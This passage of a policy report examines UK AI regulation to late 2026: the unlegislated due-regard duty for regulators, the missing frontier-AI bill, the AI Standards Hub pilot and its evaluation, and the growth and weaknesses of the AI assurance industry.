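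Ministers partly conceded this by proposing to add a legal duty later. After an initial period, "when parliamentary time allows", they expected to require regulators to have "due regard" to the five principles. British law already contains such duties. The Equality Act, for instance, requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. A body under such a duty must consider the matter properly before it decides, but it does not have to reach any particular result. A court can overturn a decision made without proper consideration.

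Suppose a regulator writes guidance on recruitment software and ignores the principle of contestability. The duty would let a rejected applicant ask a court to make the regulator reconsider. Without it, she could complain that the regulator had departed from government policy, but such a complaint would rarely succeed. The software company would owe her nothing new in either case, because the duty would bind regulators, not businesses.

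The department wrote that it would not introduce the duty if its monitoring showed that regulators were applying the principles well without it. Donelan explained this caution in her foreword: "By rushing to legislate too early, we would risk placing undue burdens on businesses."

Ministers combined the second and third of the three options they had listed in 2021. They kept the sector approach and added principles for all sectors, but made these voluntary, though the third option could have given them legal force. The first option, removing rules that held back innovation, appears mainly in the sandbox. A due-regard duty would have put the third option into law, but it would have bound only regulators.

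### The consultation and the government's reply

DSIT consulted on the white paper until 21 June 2023 and received 409 written responses. Most respondents liked the five principles. The main complaints, as the department later summarised them, were that regulators lacked the money, expertise and legal powers to apply the principles, and that different regulators would apply them differently. Many respondents also thought that people harmed by AI had no adequate way to get redress. Others pointed out that responsibility tends to fall on whoever uses a system, even where only its developer could have prevented the fault. The statutory duty had support, though some respondents feared it would make the framework rigid.

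It is harder to say how many people agreed with each proposal, because the department got some of its questions wrong. In a correction slip dated 4 July 2023, after the consultation had closed, it replaced several of the questions in the white paper's annex. People who had prepared answers from the annex had therefore worked from different wording. One question in the annex was whether making organisations disclose their use of AI would "adequately ensure transparency". The corrected question was whether this would "improve transparency", which is much easier to agree with.

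The government replied on 6 February 2024. It confirmed the five principles and kept them voluntary. It offered regulators £10 million to address the complaint about capacity, and asked the main ones to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. The money comes to well under £1 million for each of the 13 or more regulators with some remit over AI, and the Commons science committee thought it far too little. The request for plans cost almost nothing and was arguably more useful, because the leading regulators published them and outsiders could for the first time compare how each meant to apply the principles.

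The reply mostly restated the existing position on redress. It went further on developers than the white paper had, setting out how binding requirements for the most capable general-purpose models might one day work. Ministers still wanted to understand the risks better before they legislated.

### What became of the statutory duty

Ministers had a real chance to legislate for the duty in autumn 2023. That August the Commons science committee pointed out that a statutory duty required legislation, and urged them to include a short AI bill in the next King's Speech, which would set out the government's planned laws for what was likely to be the last session before an election. Ministers included no AI bill in the speech that November, although Parliament evidently had time for other bills. In February 2024 they said they would decide on the duty after looking at the regulators' plans and at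 gaps in the regulators' powers. Sunak called an election in May, less than a month after the plans were due, and lost it in July.

Labour's proposals concerned developers instead of regulators, and no government has put the duty into a bill. Many regulators have had a different duty since 2017, which is to have regard to economic growth when they use their powers. In the King's Speech of May 2026, ministers announced a Regulating for Growth Bill that would strengthen this "growth duty", as the charity Glitch notes with dismay in a briefing on AI and human rights. The law does not require regulators to weigh the government's own principles for AI.

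The same bill may put the white paper's sandbox into law. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the bill would create powers for businesses to test new products, including AI, in real conditions under supervision. If the bill passes, the part of the 2023 framework that relaxes rules will become law before the part meant to enforce the principles.

### Labour's promise on the most powerful models

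In its 2024 manifesto Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Such a law would have been much narrower than the EU's, as Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* points out. It would have left banks, hospitals and recruitment agencies to their existing regulators and added rules only for the developers of the most powerful models, where the sector approach helps least, as the previous section explained.

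The promise soon became vaguer. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new government said it would seek to establish "the appropriate legislation" for those developing such models. The speech named no bill, and neither it nor its official notes explained what the requirements would be. In June 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, was planning a more comprehensive bill for the following session, which would also cover copyright. In published evidence to Parliament's human rights committee, a witness said that even the consultation on the bill had been delayed until the new year, "if rumours are to be believed".

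The parliamentary session in which ministers first promised an AI bill ended without one, and the King's Speech opening the next session in May 2026 didn't include one either. IAPP, the professional association for privacy workers, called the bill "conspicuously absent" from the speech, and Lewis Silkin also noted the omission.

### Where legislation stands in December 2026

Britain has no general AI law and no law aimed at the most powerful models. The government has no AI bill before Parliament and has set no timetable for one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The five principles of 2023 remain voluntary, and existing regulators still deal with AI under laws that mostly do not mention it. The nearest thing to new legislation is a set of possible additions to a cyber security bill.

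Two cross-party committees have pressed for further action this autumn. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September after ten hearings, called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The committee described the law as patchy and confused and found that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". The central functions of 2023 were supposed to provide that coordination. The committee also objected that large developers can pass liability on to the often smaller organisations that use their systems. Ministers replied on 20 November and, according to Business Quarter, stressed the continuing role of specialist regulators.

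The other committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concentrated on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British arrangements. For example, the state has no legal right to examine a model before release and no power to stop a dangerous one, and developers have no general duty to report serious incidents. The committee's proposals include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. This would go much further than the duty proposed in 2023, which would have applied only to regulators and required them to consider the principles.

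Ministers had seemed to be moving in this direction. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also denied that he had written to cabinet colleagues the week before about AI regulation. Two weeks after the letter, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, for openDemocracy, that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

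Ministers did not need to find time for a new bill because they had carried over the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill from the previous session, as techUK records. They had drafted it to update 2018 rules on the security of essential services such as energy, health and water, and to tighten incident reporting. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against AI-driven cyber attacks and "loss of control" of AI systems. He gave the reporting of near misses as an example.

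Within days the government had proposed a new clause. Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article for UnHerd, that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and to test their systems. If Parliament passes it in that form, it will partly provide the powers of access that the business committee found missing. But a bill about essential services is an odd place to regulate AI developers. Business Quarter reports that Andy Burnham, who is now prime minister, accepts that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. The bill had not become law by the start of December.

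Burnham set out his own position before the House of Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November. He proposed four principles for an agreement among the G20 countries, according to the official transcript, the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), and Business Quarter's summary:

- people keep control of AI systems
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
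- independent experts check how developers manage those risks
- the technology develops in ways that benefit people

When asked about an AI bill, he indicated that agreement on common international principles should come first. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and he hopes for agreement at its summit that November. He accepted that governments might have to start work on safeguards sooner. But if a British bill does wait for the summit, it will reach Parliament more than three years after Labour's manifesto.

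Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected a law on frontier AI. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it legislated, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026). He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that he defended the existing arrangement, in which each regulator oversees AI in its own sector. Ministers took the same position in September 2021 because they thought the harms of AI differed too much between uses for a single law. Reynolds instead argues that Britain depends on American models and cannot risk annoying the companies that make them.

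His remarks are in tension with the rest of the government's policy. Burnham wants independent experts to check developers' work, and the clause Smith described would let ministers test their systems. One can reconcile the two, since a power to inspect a company when there is cause for concern is milder than a duty to submit every new model, but no minister appears to have explained it that way.

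The worry about access has some basis. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the business committee describes them as outside British jurisdiction. According to a Guardian report that Constantin cites, officials fear that if a new regulator is created, the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, could lose its early access to American systems. The institute has that access only because the companies agree to it, and Narayan told Parliament in October that ministers had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to keep it. The committee, by contrast, concluded that because voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access, Britain needs a legal right to see the models.

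Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain. The EU has done this for its own market, where duties on the makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The big American developers still sell there, which counts against the idea that any binding rule drives them away. It is weaker evidence about what they would do in Britain, because leaving a much smaller market would lose them less business.

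## The AI Standards Hub pilot

Ministers also promised to pilot an AI Standards Hub, which they could do without Parliament. The Hub would help British companies, researchers and charities take part in writing the technical standards that AI developers and users worldwide follow. The pilot began in October 2022, later than promised, and the Hub still exists. It has taught many people about standards, but there is little evidence that it has changed any standard.

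### Why ministers wanted standards

A government that leaves AI to existing regulators still has to tell companies what good practice is. A principle such as "appropriate transparency" is too general to show a company which records to keep or what to tell its customers. A standard can specify both, and ministers don't have to write it. The 2023 white paper relied on standards for this reason. In *Shaping tomorrow*, DSIT's June 2026 strategy for digital standards, ministers described standards as "a more flexible alternative to regulation" because they are voluntary and can change without legislation.

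Ministers also wanted influence abroad. A company that builds its product to an international standard can sell it more easily in many countries, and it has a head start if its own engineers helped write the standard. DSIT warned that some governments use standards to extend their control over new technologies. Brexit was another reason to seek influence through standards. Britain lost its vote on EU law, but BSI, its national standards body, still belongs to CEN and CENELEC, which write the European standards for the EU's AI Act.

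The economic case is less solid. DSIT cites a study published by BSI that attributes about 23% of Britain's economic growth since 2000 to standards. But BSI sells standards, and it is hard to separate the effect of standards from that of other changes over those years.

### How ISO and IEC write a standard

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint subcommittee called SC 42, which they set up in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, one for each country. A standard normally goes through five steps:

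1. A member proposes it. The members vote on whether to start, and several of them must promise experts.
2. A working group of those experts writes a draft.
3. National bodies send comments, and the group revises the draft until no important objection is left standing.
4. National bodies vote on the revised draft. It passes if two thirds of the active members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
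5. Members vote yes or no on the final text, unless the previous vote led to no technical changes. ISO and IEC then publish it.

This process commonly takes about three years. In Britain, the BSI committee ART/1 agrees the national comments and decides how to vote. If a patients' charity wanted a draft to require companies to consult the people their system affects, it could apply to join ART/1 or send its proposal to BSI while the draft was open for public comment. If ART/1 agreed, the proposal would go to SC 42 as a British comment, and the working group would have to respond.

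Britain has one vote among several dozen, so it gains most of its influence by supplying experts who help write the drafts. The Hub was supposed to increase the number of people willing and able to do that.

ISO/IEC 42001, the example in the 2021 strategy, is a management system standard, so it does not test particular products. For software that reads X-rays, it sets no limit on how many tumours the software may miss. To meet the standard, the company that makes the software would have to put someone in charge of AI risks, assess how the software could affect patients, monitor it in use and correct what goes wrong.

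ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in December 2023, and BSI adopted it as a British Standard. Companies can pay an outside body to certify that they follow it. BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* reported on 27 January 2026 that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which checks the certifiers, had given its first accreditation for this standard to BSI. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* reports that 26% of business leaders in a global BSI survey said their organisations were taking steps to align with the standard. BSI sells this certification, and an organisation could be "taking steps" without having done much.

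This history weakens the argument that standards are flexible. SC 42 was already drafting ISO/IEC 42001 when the strategy came out in September 2021, and Britain had no accredited certifier for it until more than four years later. VSL, the Dutch national measurement institute, makes the general point in *Metrology as a cornerstone for trustworthy AI* that AI moves fast, while standards depend on slow work towards consensus. Standards don't have to wait for parliamentary time, but several dozen countries have to agree on them.

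### How a voluntary standard can help prove compliance

A law can give a standard legal weight without making it compulsory. For instance, British law requires toys to be safe, and ministers can "designate" a toy standard by publishing a reference to it. The law then presumes that a toy that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer can ignore the standard but then has to show another way that the toy is safe.

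The EU's AI Act uses the same method. The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, and the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards that fill in the detail. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. These standards are late, and White reports in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* that some European organisations say they cannot comply with the Act effectively without them. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a substitute, because it helps a company manage AI in line with its own objectives, while the Act protects other people's health, safety and rights. European committees therefore started work on a separate standard for the Act.

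Britain has no AI law to which ministers could attach a standard in this way. Makers of software that counts as a medical device can use the standards designated under medical device rules, but a company that sells recruitment software has no such route. Following ISO/IEC 42001 could still help that company, since a regulator might recommend the standard in guidance, a customer might require it in a contract, and a court might accept compliance as evidence of reasonable care. None of these gives the company the certainty of a legal presumption. In this respect standards are a weaker tool in Britain than in the EU, although British ministers have talked of them as an alternative to regulation.

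### The objection that industry writes the rules

Critics object that the companies that make AI dominate the committees, and that engineers are the wrong people to settle questions of value. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) argues that AI providers increasingly set the standards that others use to judge the providers' systems. This can happen without anyone intending it, because committee work takes years and is mostly unpaid, so the people who can do it tend to be those whose employers have a commercial reason to send them.

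A standard can explain how to measure different kinds of fairness, but choosing between them takes a political or moral judgement. For example, a bank could treat fairness as lending to everyone who would repay and no one else, or as approving the same share of applicants from every group. Suppose it has 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and 80 people in one group and 60 in the other would repay. If the bank could identify those people perfectly and lent only to them, it would approve 80% of one group and 60% of the other. To make the rates equal, it would have to refuse people who would repay or lend to people who would not.

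One reply is that standards can leave such choices to others. ISO/IEC 42001 largely does this. An organisation following it must assess effects on people and record its decisions, but the standard does not prescribe what those decisions should be. Florian Ostmann, who led the Hub's work at the Alan Turing Institute, described standards at its 2026 summit as a "complementary tool to regulation", according to White. This works well where the law already settles the choice. The Equality Act settles some questions about lending, but the bank would decide the rest itself, because the government's principle of fairness has no legal force.

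The other reply is to bring different people into the committees. The Paris Peace Forum's *AI Standards Hub* (2025), a summary of the project for the AI Action Summit, calls for more participation by civil society and more expertise in human rights. The UN's human rights office helped organise the Hub's 2026 summit. But charities are unlikely to change a draft standard by attending a conference. They would probably need someone on the drafting committee, and paying for that person to sit on it for three years is much harder than inviting charities to an event.

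### From announcement to launch

On 12 January 2022 ministers announced that the Alan Turing Institute would lead the AI Standards Hub pilot, with support from BSI and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains Britain's measurement standards. In its press release, *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, the government promised a series of roundtables before the pilot began.

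The Hub opened on 12 October 2022, with 108 people attending in person and 916 online. This was almost seven months after the command paper's deadline for the pilot and 20 days after the later deadline in the strategy's web version. At the launch, BSI's head of standards promoted ISO/IEC 42001 as one of the most important standards for businesses, according to Computer Weekly's *Turing launches government-backed AI standards information hub*.

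The pilot ran until March 2023. The government gave it about £1.3 million, and the three partners contributed staff time and other resources. The Hub divided its work into four parts.

| Part | What it offers | What it had by the end of the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Observatory | A searchable database of standards, including drafts, and a library of policy documents | 346 standards and 98 policy documents |
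| Community | Webinars, workshops, online discussion and a forum for regulators | Three webinars, six workshops and three sessions of the forum |
| Training | Online courses and live sessions on how standards work | Seven online modules |
| Research | Reports and articles on standards and AI policy | Two reports and 16 blog posts |

The regulators' forum mattered most for the government's wider approach, because ministers expected regulators to apply the principles with the help of standards. Before the forum began, regulators had told the Hub that they lacked the time to influence standards and did not understand them well enough. The forum reached 71 people from 25 regulatory bodies.

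### What the evaluators found

DSIT commissioned the consultancy Oxford Information Labs to evaluate the pilot. *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023) judged it "extremely successful", based on a survey of 29 users, interviews with 16 participants, a questionnaire for DSIT and the three partners, and the partners' own monitoring reports. DSIT, which had paid for the Hub, ran the survey and the interviews.

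The 29 users were 3.34% of the 869 people who had opened accounts. The best-known result is that nearly 70% (17 of the 25 who answered, or 68%) agreed that the Hub was helping the British AI community influence and engage with standards. Users gave a score from one to ten, and the evaluators seem to have counted six or higher as agreement. The 82.4% who thought the Hub a good place to collaborate must be 14 people out of 17, since no other fraction with 29 or fewer respondents gives that percentage.

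A third result is unclear. Taylor and colleagues report that 67% agreed that the Hub was helping to give Britain an internationally recognised voice in the development of standards, but they print the same statement again with 56% agreeing. One of the figures probably belongs to one of the survey's similar statements about market behaviour and policy decisions.

The evaluators urged caution about the percentages and noted that people who had lost interest in the Hub were less likely to reply. When the government published the evaluation in October 2023, its summary, DSIT's *AI Standards Hub*, repeated all three percentages without the number of respondents and claimed that the evidence showed the Hub's "great impact".

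There is reasonable evidence that the Hub made people more aware of standards. Most survey respondents said they had previously known little about the subject or only part of it. The survey was small, but it isn't the only evidence. Users searched the database more than 6,000 times in six months, and interviewees from several sectors called it a useful guide to a field that outsiders found "impenetrable".

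There is much less evidence that the Hub influenced standards. It encouraged users to comment on four drafts, and people clicked through to BSI's drafts 793 times. It also held a workshop to inform an ISO/IEC standard on transparency. But Taylor and colleagues do not report how many comments users sent, or any wording that a committee changed because of them. Most interviewees said they could not judge whether the Hub had affected the adoption of standards. Six months was too short to expect much, given how long a standard takes to write. The partners wanted in future to measure changes in British participation, which would have been a better test.

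The evaluation also described several weaknesses:

- The partners could not plan far ahead because they did not know who would pay after March 2023.
- Civil society took little part, and interest was concentrated around London.
- The Hub struggled to turn discussions into joint work, and its legal agreements with other organisations were slow.
- Its performance indicators had no targets.
- Users wanted simpler material and practical advice for their own industries.

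The partners hoped that DSIT would keep contributing money, while DSIT wanted them to take over ownership and find other funders. The evaluators advised them to spend the next six months on a plan for the following two to three years.

### The missing toolkit

The evaluators' detailed list of the pilot's products does not include the standards toolkit that the strategy had promised to explore. Officials probably folded the idea into the Hub, since the January 2022 announcement included "tools and guidance" for people who wanted to help write standards, and the online courses cover some of the same material. Ministers had only said they would explore the idea, so they did not strictly break a promise. But in 2023 users were still asking for guidance on how to take part in standards committees, which the toolkit was meant to provide.

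### The Hub in 2025 and 2026

The Hub still runs its database and training, and UKAS has joined the three original partners. Its main events are now annual summits. It held the first in London in March 2025 and the second in Glasgow a year later, with speakers from ISO, IEC, the American standards agency NIST and Google DeepMind. It appears to communicate less often than during the pilot, when it sent a newsletter every two weeks. The AI Standards Hub's *Newsletters* page lists six between February 2025 and June 2026.

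The clearest case of British influence on an AI standard in these years is EN 304 223, a European standard on protecting AI systems from cyber attack. It builds on a British code of practice, and DSIT credits its own officials and the National Cyber Security Centre with much of the work. The Hub may have helped, since its *Events* page lists a consultation session on the draft. But the government influenced the text mainly by sending its own experts and a document they had already written.

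Ministers have also limited what they expect standards to do. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament (December 2025), Narayan supported ISO and IEC standards as practical guidance for organisations that use AI. For general-purpose systems, he pointed to the government's own experts, including the AI Security Institute.

The AI Standards Hub names DSIT as its government backer but does not state the amount of funding. DSIT commissioned a further independent evaluation. The introduction to its user survey covers engagement, awareness, training and collaboration, much as the first one did. No results have been found. In the June 2026 standards strategy, ministers named the Hub as one way to help people take part in standards bodies and promised to report on progress every year.

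The Alan Turing Institute, which led the pilot, has since changed course. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* recommended that it put national resilience, security and defence at the centre of its work. Burnham has abolished DSIT, another of the organisations behind the Hub. Dunlop explains in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that AI policy went to the Cabinet Office and a new office for the prime minister, digital policy to the culture department and science to the business department. The Hub's work touches all three areas, and the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* page, which records the split, does not specify which body is now responsible for the Hub.

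## The plan for an AI assurance industry

A standard is of little use to a buyer unless somebody checks who meets it. Ministers wanted private firms to do much of this checking, and in the 2021 strategy they gave the CDEI three months to work out how an industry of such firms could grow. The CDEI published *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) on 8 December, two weeks before the deadline, together with an extended version under the same title.

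The roadmap set a goal for Britain to have a "thriving and effective" AI assurance ecosystem within five years, by 8 December 2026. This would be a network of firms and public bodies able to verify independently that AI systems do what their makers claim. The government estimates that several hundred companies in Britain now sell AI assurance, but it has admitted that it doesn't know how good their services are, and no general AI law requires anyone to buy them.

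### What assurance has to achieve

The CDEI divided the task into two problems. The information problem is to get reliable evidence about whether a system deserves trust. The communication problem is to pass that evidence to the people who have to decide, at a level of detail they can use. For example, a hospital manager considering software to read scans cannot do much with 200 pages of test results, or with a certification badge if she doesn't know what the supplier did to earn it.

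Both problems matter because patients suffer if the manager trusts bad software and miss the benefit of good software if she turns it down. The CDEI therefore aimed for "justified trust", where people trust a system that deserves it.

It modelled its plan on accountancy. An audit involves three parties: the company that is responsible for the accounts, the auditor who examines them, and the investor or lender who relies on the result. An audit also needs an agreed subject, criteria to judge it by, enough good evidence, and a conclusion. In 2021 the criteria were the weak point for AI. The CDEI conceded that existing AI "audits" were closer to advice, because without accepted standards they depended heavily on the auditor's own judgement.

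It sorted the people and organisations involved into four groups:

- the supply chain, which runs from developers through the executives who buy a system and the staff who use it to the people it affects
- the firms that provide assurance
- independent researchers, journalists and campaigners
- supporting bodies, such as government, regulators, standards bodies, professional institutes and the accreditation bodies that check the checkers

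The CDEI then named six areas that needed work.

| Priority area | Position in 2021, according to the CDEI | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Limited, and mostly about protecting reputations | Buyers who know which risks they answer for and ask for evidence |
| Market | Small, fragmented and geared to developers | Competing providers with a full range of tests and services |
| Standards | Many projects, few of them useful for assurance | Common ways to measure risk, and standards for managing it |
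| Professionalisation | No clear route | A profession that answers for the quality of its work |
| Regulation | A few regulators had made a start | Rules specific enough for an assurer to check |
| Independent research | Weak links with industry | Companies that let outside researchers look for faults |

The CDEI could do little of this itself. It promised to write a guide, advise other parts of government, and hold events and forums, but it had no power to force companies to commission audits or regulators to require them.

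### The comparison with audit and cyber security

The comparison with financial audit holds in one important respect. AI buyers, like investors reading a company's accounts, can rarely check the evidence themselves and have good reason not to take the other side's word for it.

British company law requires most large companies to have their accounts audited, whereas a company that uses AI can usually choose whether to have it checked. Accounting standards specify in great detail how to measure profit, but there is no comparable standard for measuring fairness. An auditor also examines a year that is over, whereas a developer may update an AI system the week after an assurer has tested it, or a customer may start using it on a different group of people.

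Even with laws and standards in place, audits can fail. The CDEI cited Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to show false emissions figures in tests, and the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies had a conflict of interest because their customers were the banks selling the securities, and developers who hire their own assurers create the same conflict.

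The CDEI used cyber security mainly to show how large an AI assurance industry could become. In 2019 the British cyber security industry employed 43,000 full-time workers and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy. The CDEI also admired the industry's relationship with outside researchers, whom many companies pay to report security flaws, and wanted AI companies to be as open.

Companies have less incentive to pay for AI assurance than for cyber security, because the harm from AI can fall mostly on other people. A retailer whose network is broken into by criminals loses its own money and data, so it has reason to pay for protection. If its recruitment software treats older applicants unfairly, most of the loss falls on the applicants, who will probably never find out. The retailer may still worry about its reputation or a claim in an employment tribunal, but these are weaker and less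 certain incentives than the prospect of its network going down.

### An employer buys a CV-screening tool

Suppose a retailer receives 1,000 applications for management jobs, 600 from men and 400 from women, and is thinking of buying software that ranks CVs. Its managers would read only the CVs that the software selects.

In a **bias audit**, an assurer examines a system's inputs and outputs to see whether it treats groups unfairly. If hiring software puts through 20% of the men and 12% of the women in a trial, a woman's chance is three fifths of a man's. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below four fifths as a warning sign. British equality law has no such threshold, but an employer must be able to justify a neutral-looking rule that puts women at a disadvantage.

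The audit would therefore measure the gap and perhaps identify its cause, such as the software marking down career breaks. It would not settle whether an unbroken career matters enough in this job to justify the gap. The auditor can also only compare groups for which the retailer has data. Many applicants will not have disclosed a disability, so the software could be rejecting disabled people at a high rate without the audit showing it. The CDEI recognised that good privacy practice is to collect as little personal data as possible, while a test for unfairness may need more.

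An **impact assessment** is broader and less exact. Before buying, the retailer would ask whom the software could harm and how. It might realise that rejected applicants will get no explanation, or that busy managers will accept the ranking without question. It could then have someone read a sample of the rejected CVs every month, a useful check that the bias audit would not have prompted. But the assessment is a forecast, and its quality depends on whether the people writing it are honest and know enough about recruitment to think of the right problems.

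A **certificate** means that an independent body has tested something against a standard and found that it passed. The retailer has to check what was tested. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard described in the previous section, means that the supplier has a proper system for managing AI risks. That is a reason to think better of the supplier, but it has no bearing on the gap between 20% and 12%. Certifying the software itself as fair would require an agreed standard of fairness, and the CDEI thought it very unlikely that one standard could suit every use.

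None of the three would show the retailer whether the software picks people who turn out to be good managers. A performance test might show that its choices match the retailer's past hiring decisions nine times out of ten, but if those decisions were poor, the software has learned to repeat them. The CDEI made the general point that a test can show whether a system meets its requirements, but not whether those requirements were the right ones. The retailer could track how its hires perform, but it would never learn how the rejected applicants would have done. It would also have no guarantee that the software will behave the same way after the supplier's next update, or that a tribunal would find its use lawful.

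Evidence from the supplier may also be selective. For example, the supplier may have commissioned an audit that covers sex but not age because it expected a better result on sex. The CDEI called this "ethics washing" and saw it as a danger in a market where companies buy assurance mainly to protect their reputations.

### How far the market had grown by 2024

The CDEI attached no numbers to its five-year goal. The best figures come from DSIT's 2024 market study, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, for which the consultancy Frontier Economics estimated the industry's size. By then the CDEI had become a unit of DSIT called the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

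The consultancy counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in Britain, with about 12,572 staff. Their gross value added, which is roughly the value of what they produce minus what they buy from others, was an estimated £1.01 billion. Relative to the size of the economy, the market was bigger than in the United States, Germany or France. Only 84 firms specialised in AI assurance, though an earlier government study had found just 17. Some of that increase may be due to a more thorough search, since the earlier study covered the whole AI sector.

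These are respectable numbers for an industry that hardly existed in 2021, but it was still about a quarter of the size the cyber security industry had reached in 2019, with fewer than a third of the staff.

However, the total is a poor measure of independent checking. The largest group, 225 firms, were AI developers. Another 182 were diversified firms that sell assurance alongside other services, and 33 were companies that use AI and have in-house assurance teams. Developers know their own models best, so their tests are valuable, but the CDEI's goal was independent verification. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer.

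DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the government's next plan for the industry, describes independent firms as a relatively small part of the market. It gives a total of "over 524" companies in the minister's foreword and 161 "UK-based assurance firms" in the introduction, without explaining how the two figures relate.

The forecasts are even harder to rely on. In November 2024 DSIT thought the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing as it had over the previous five years. Ten months later the forecast was £18.8 billion, provided Britain removed the barriers to widespread use of AI. The first forecast implies growth of about 18% a year and the second about 30%. Both were still in use in June 2026. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* gives the government's £18.8 billion but also quotes an industry representative who expects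 the market to grow "six-fold".

No newer count of firms or staff has been found. *One year on*, the industry body techUK's programme for a conference in September 2026, still used the 2024 figures. It is therefore uncertain whether the industry has thrived since 2024.

### Whether the services work

The goal was also for assurance to be effective, and the government's assessment of this is less favourable. In September 2025 DSIT wrote that the quality of the goods and services on the market was "currently unclear". It found some certificates for people who do assurance work, but none from an organisation accredited by UKAS, and it thought the quality of the certificates was difficult to judge.

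DSIT also cited the World Privacy Forum, a research group, which had found that as many as 38% of the AI governance tools it reviewed might use measurements that could cause harm. The review was international, so the figure does not show how British firms in particular perform.

Assurers named two practical obstacles, one of which was finding qualified staff. The work can require knowledge of machine learning, law, standards and the customer's industry, and few people have all of these. The Alan Turing Institute and DSIT studied the skills of AI auditors and found that firms relied on training their own, because relevant courses were expensive and few were of practical use. They also found that newcomers had no clear route into the job.

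The other obstacle was access to information. An assurer may need anything from a few documents to the model's inner workings, and customers often refuse to share these because they fear losing trade secrets. In the retailer's case, the customer may not have the information, because only the software's developer does.

By then, ISO and IEC had published ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the CDEI wanted most. Standards for testing performance and measuring bias also existed, though few firms had adopted them. UKAS was developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI received the first in January 2026. An employer can now find a certifier whose competence UKAS has checked, at least for that standard.

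The CDEI's goal is about half met. Britain has an assurance industry, which was growing when the government last measured it, but there is no good evidence that the industry is effective. Some of the things it needs to be effective, such as a recognised profession, do not exist yet.

### Why demand is weak

The 2024 study found that supply and demand were both below their potential. DSIT estimated the gap between what firms were earning from assurance and what customers might spend at between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion, a wide range that shows how little was known about demand.

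As part of the study, the consultancy DG Cities surveyed 1,347 business leaders. Only 44% felt comfortable showing that their organisation's AI complied with existing British rules. Nearly all respondents had heard of risk assessments (98%) and performance tests (94%), which companies use for many other purposes. Fewer knew of bias audits (62%), and only 35% had heard of red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

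DSIT concluded that companies did not understand AI's risks or what assurance could do about them. This is probably true, but the explanation is incomplete, because the retailer in the example could understand a bias audit and still decide against one. It would pay for the audit, while most of the benefit would go to applicants. A rejected applicant might also use a bad result as evidence in a tribunal. And the retailer loses nothing by waiting if its competitors don't commission audits either.

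The pattern of demand fits this explanation. Specialist firms found their main customers in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where regulators already expect companies to show that their products and controls work. Foreign laws also affected demand. Research cited by DSIT, and conducted for the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (a group of four British regulators), suggested that more British customers were looking to the EU's AI Act and New York's bias audit law when they sought assurance. New York City forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year, a requirement the British retailer does not face.

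The CDEI wrote in 2021 that regulators could drive demand for assurance by turning their concerns into requirements that an assurer could check. Ministers instead published voluntary principles that are too general to test a system against, though regulators can still demand evidence under the laws they already enforce. The DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* reports that most of the assurance firms in the forum's research stressed the need for well-defined and universally accepted standards, and for accreditation against them.

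If Parliament had made bias audits compulsory in 2021, employers would have had to buy them from an industry with few qualified people and no agreed method, and many would have bought the cheapest report that satisfied the law. That is a good argument for building up the industry before requiring anyone to use it, but ministers have not said when they would impose that requirement.

### What the government did about it

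Ministers relied on information and encouragement. In 2024 they planned an online platform to bring together guidance and tools, and a glossary to help companies compare British and foreign terms. They were also developing AI Management Essentials, a free questionnaire that companies could use to check their practices against the main points of ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and an American framework.

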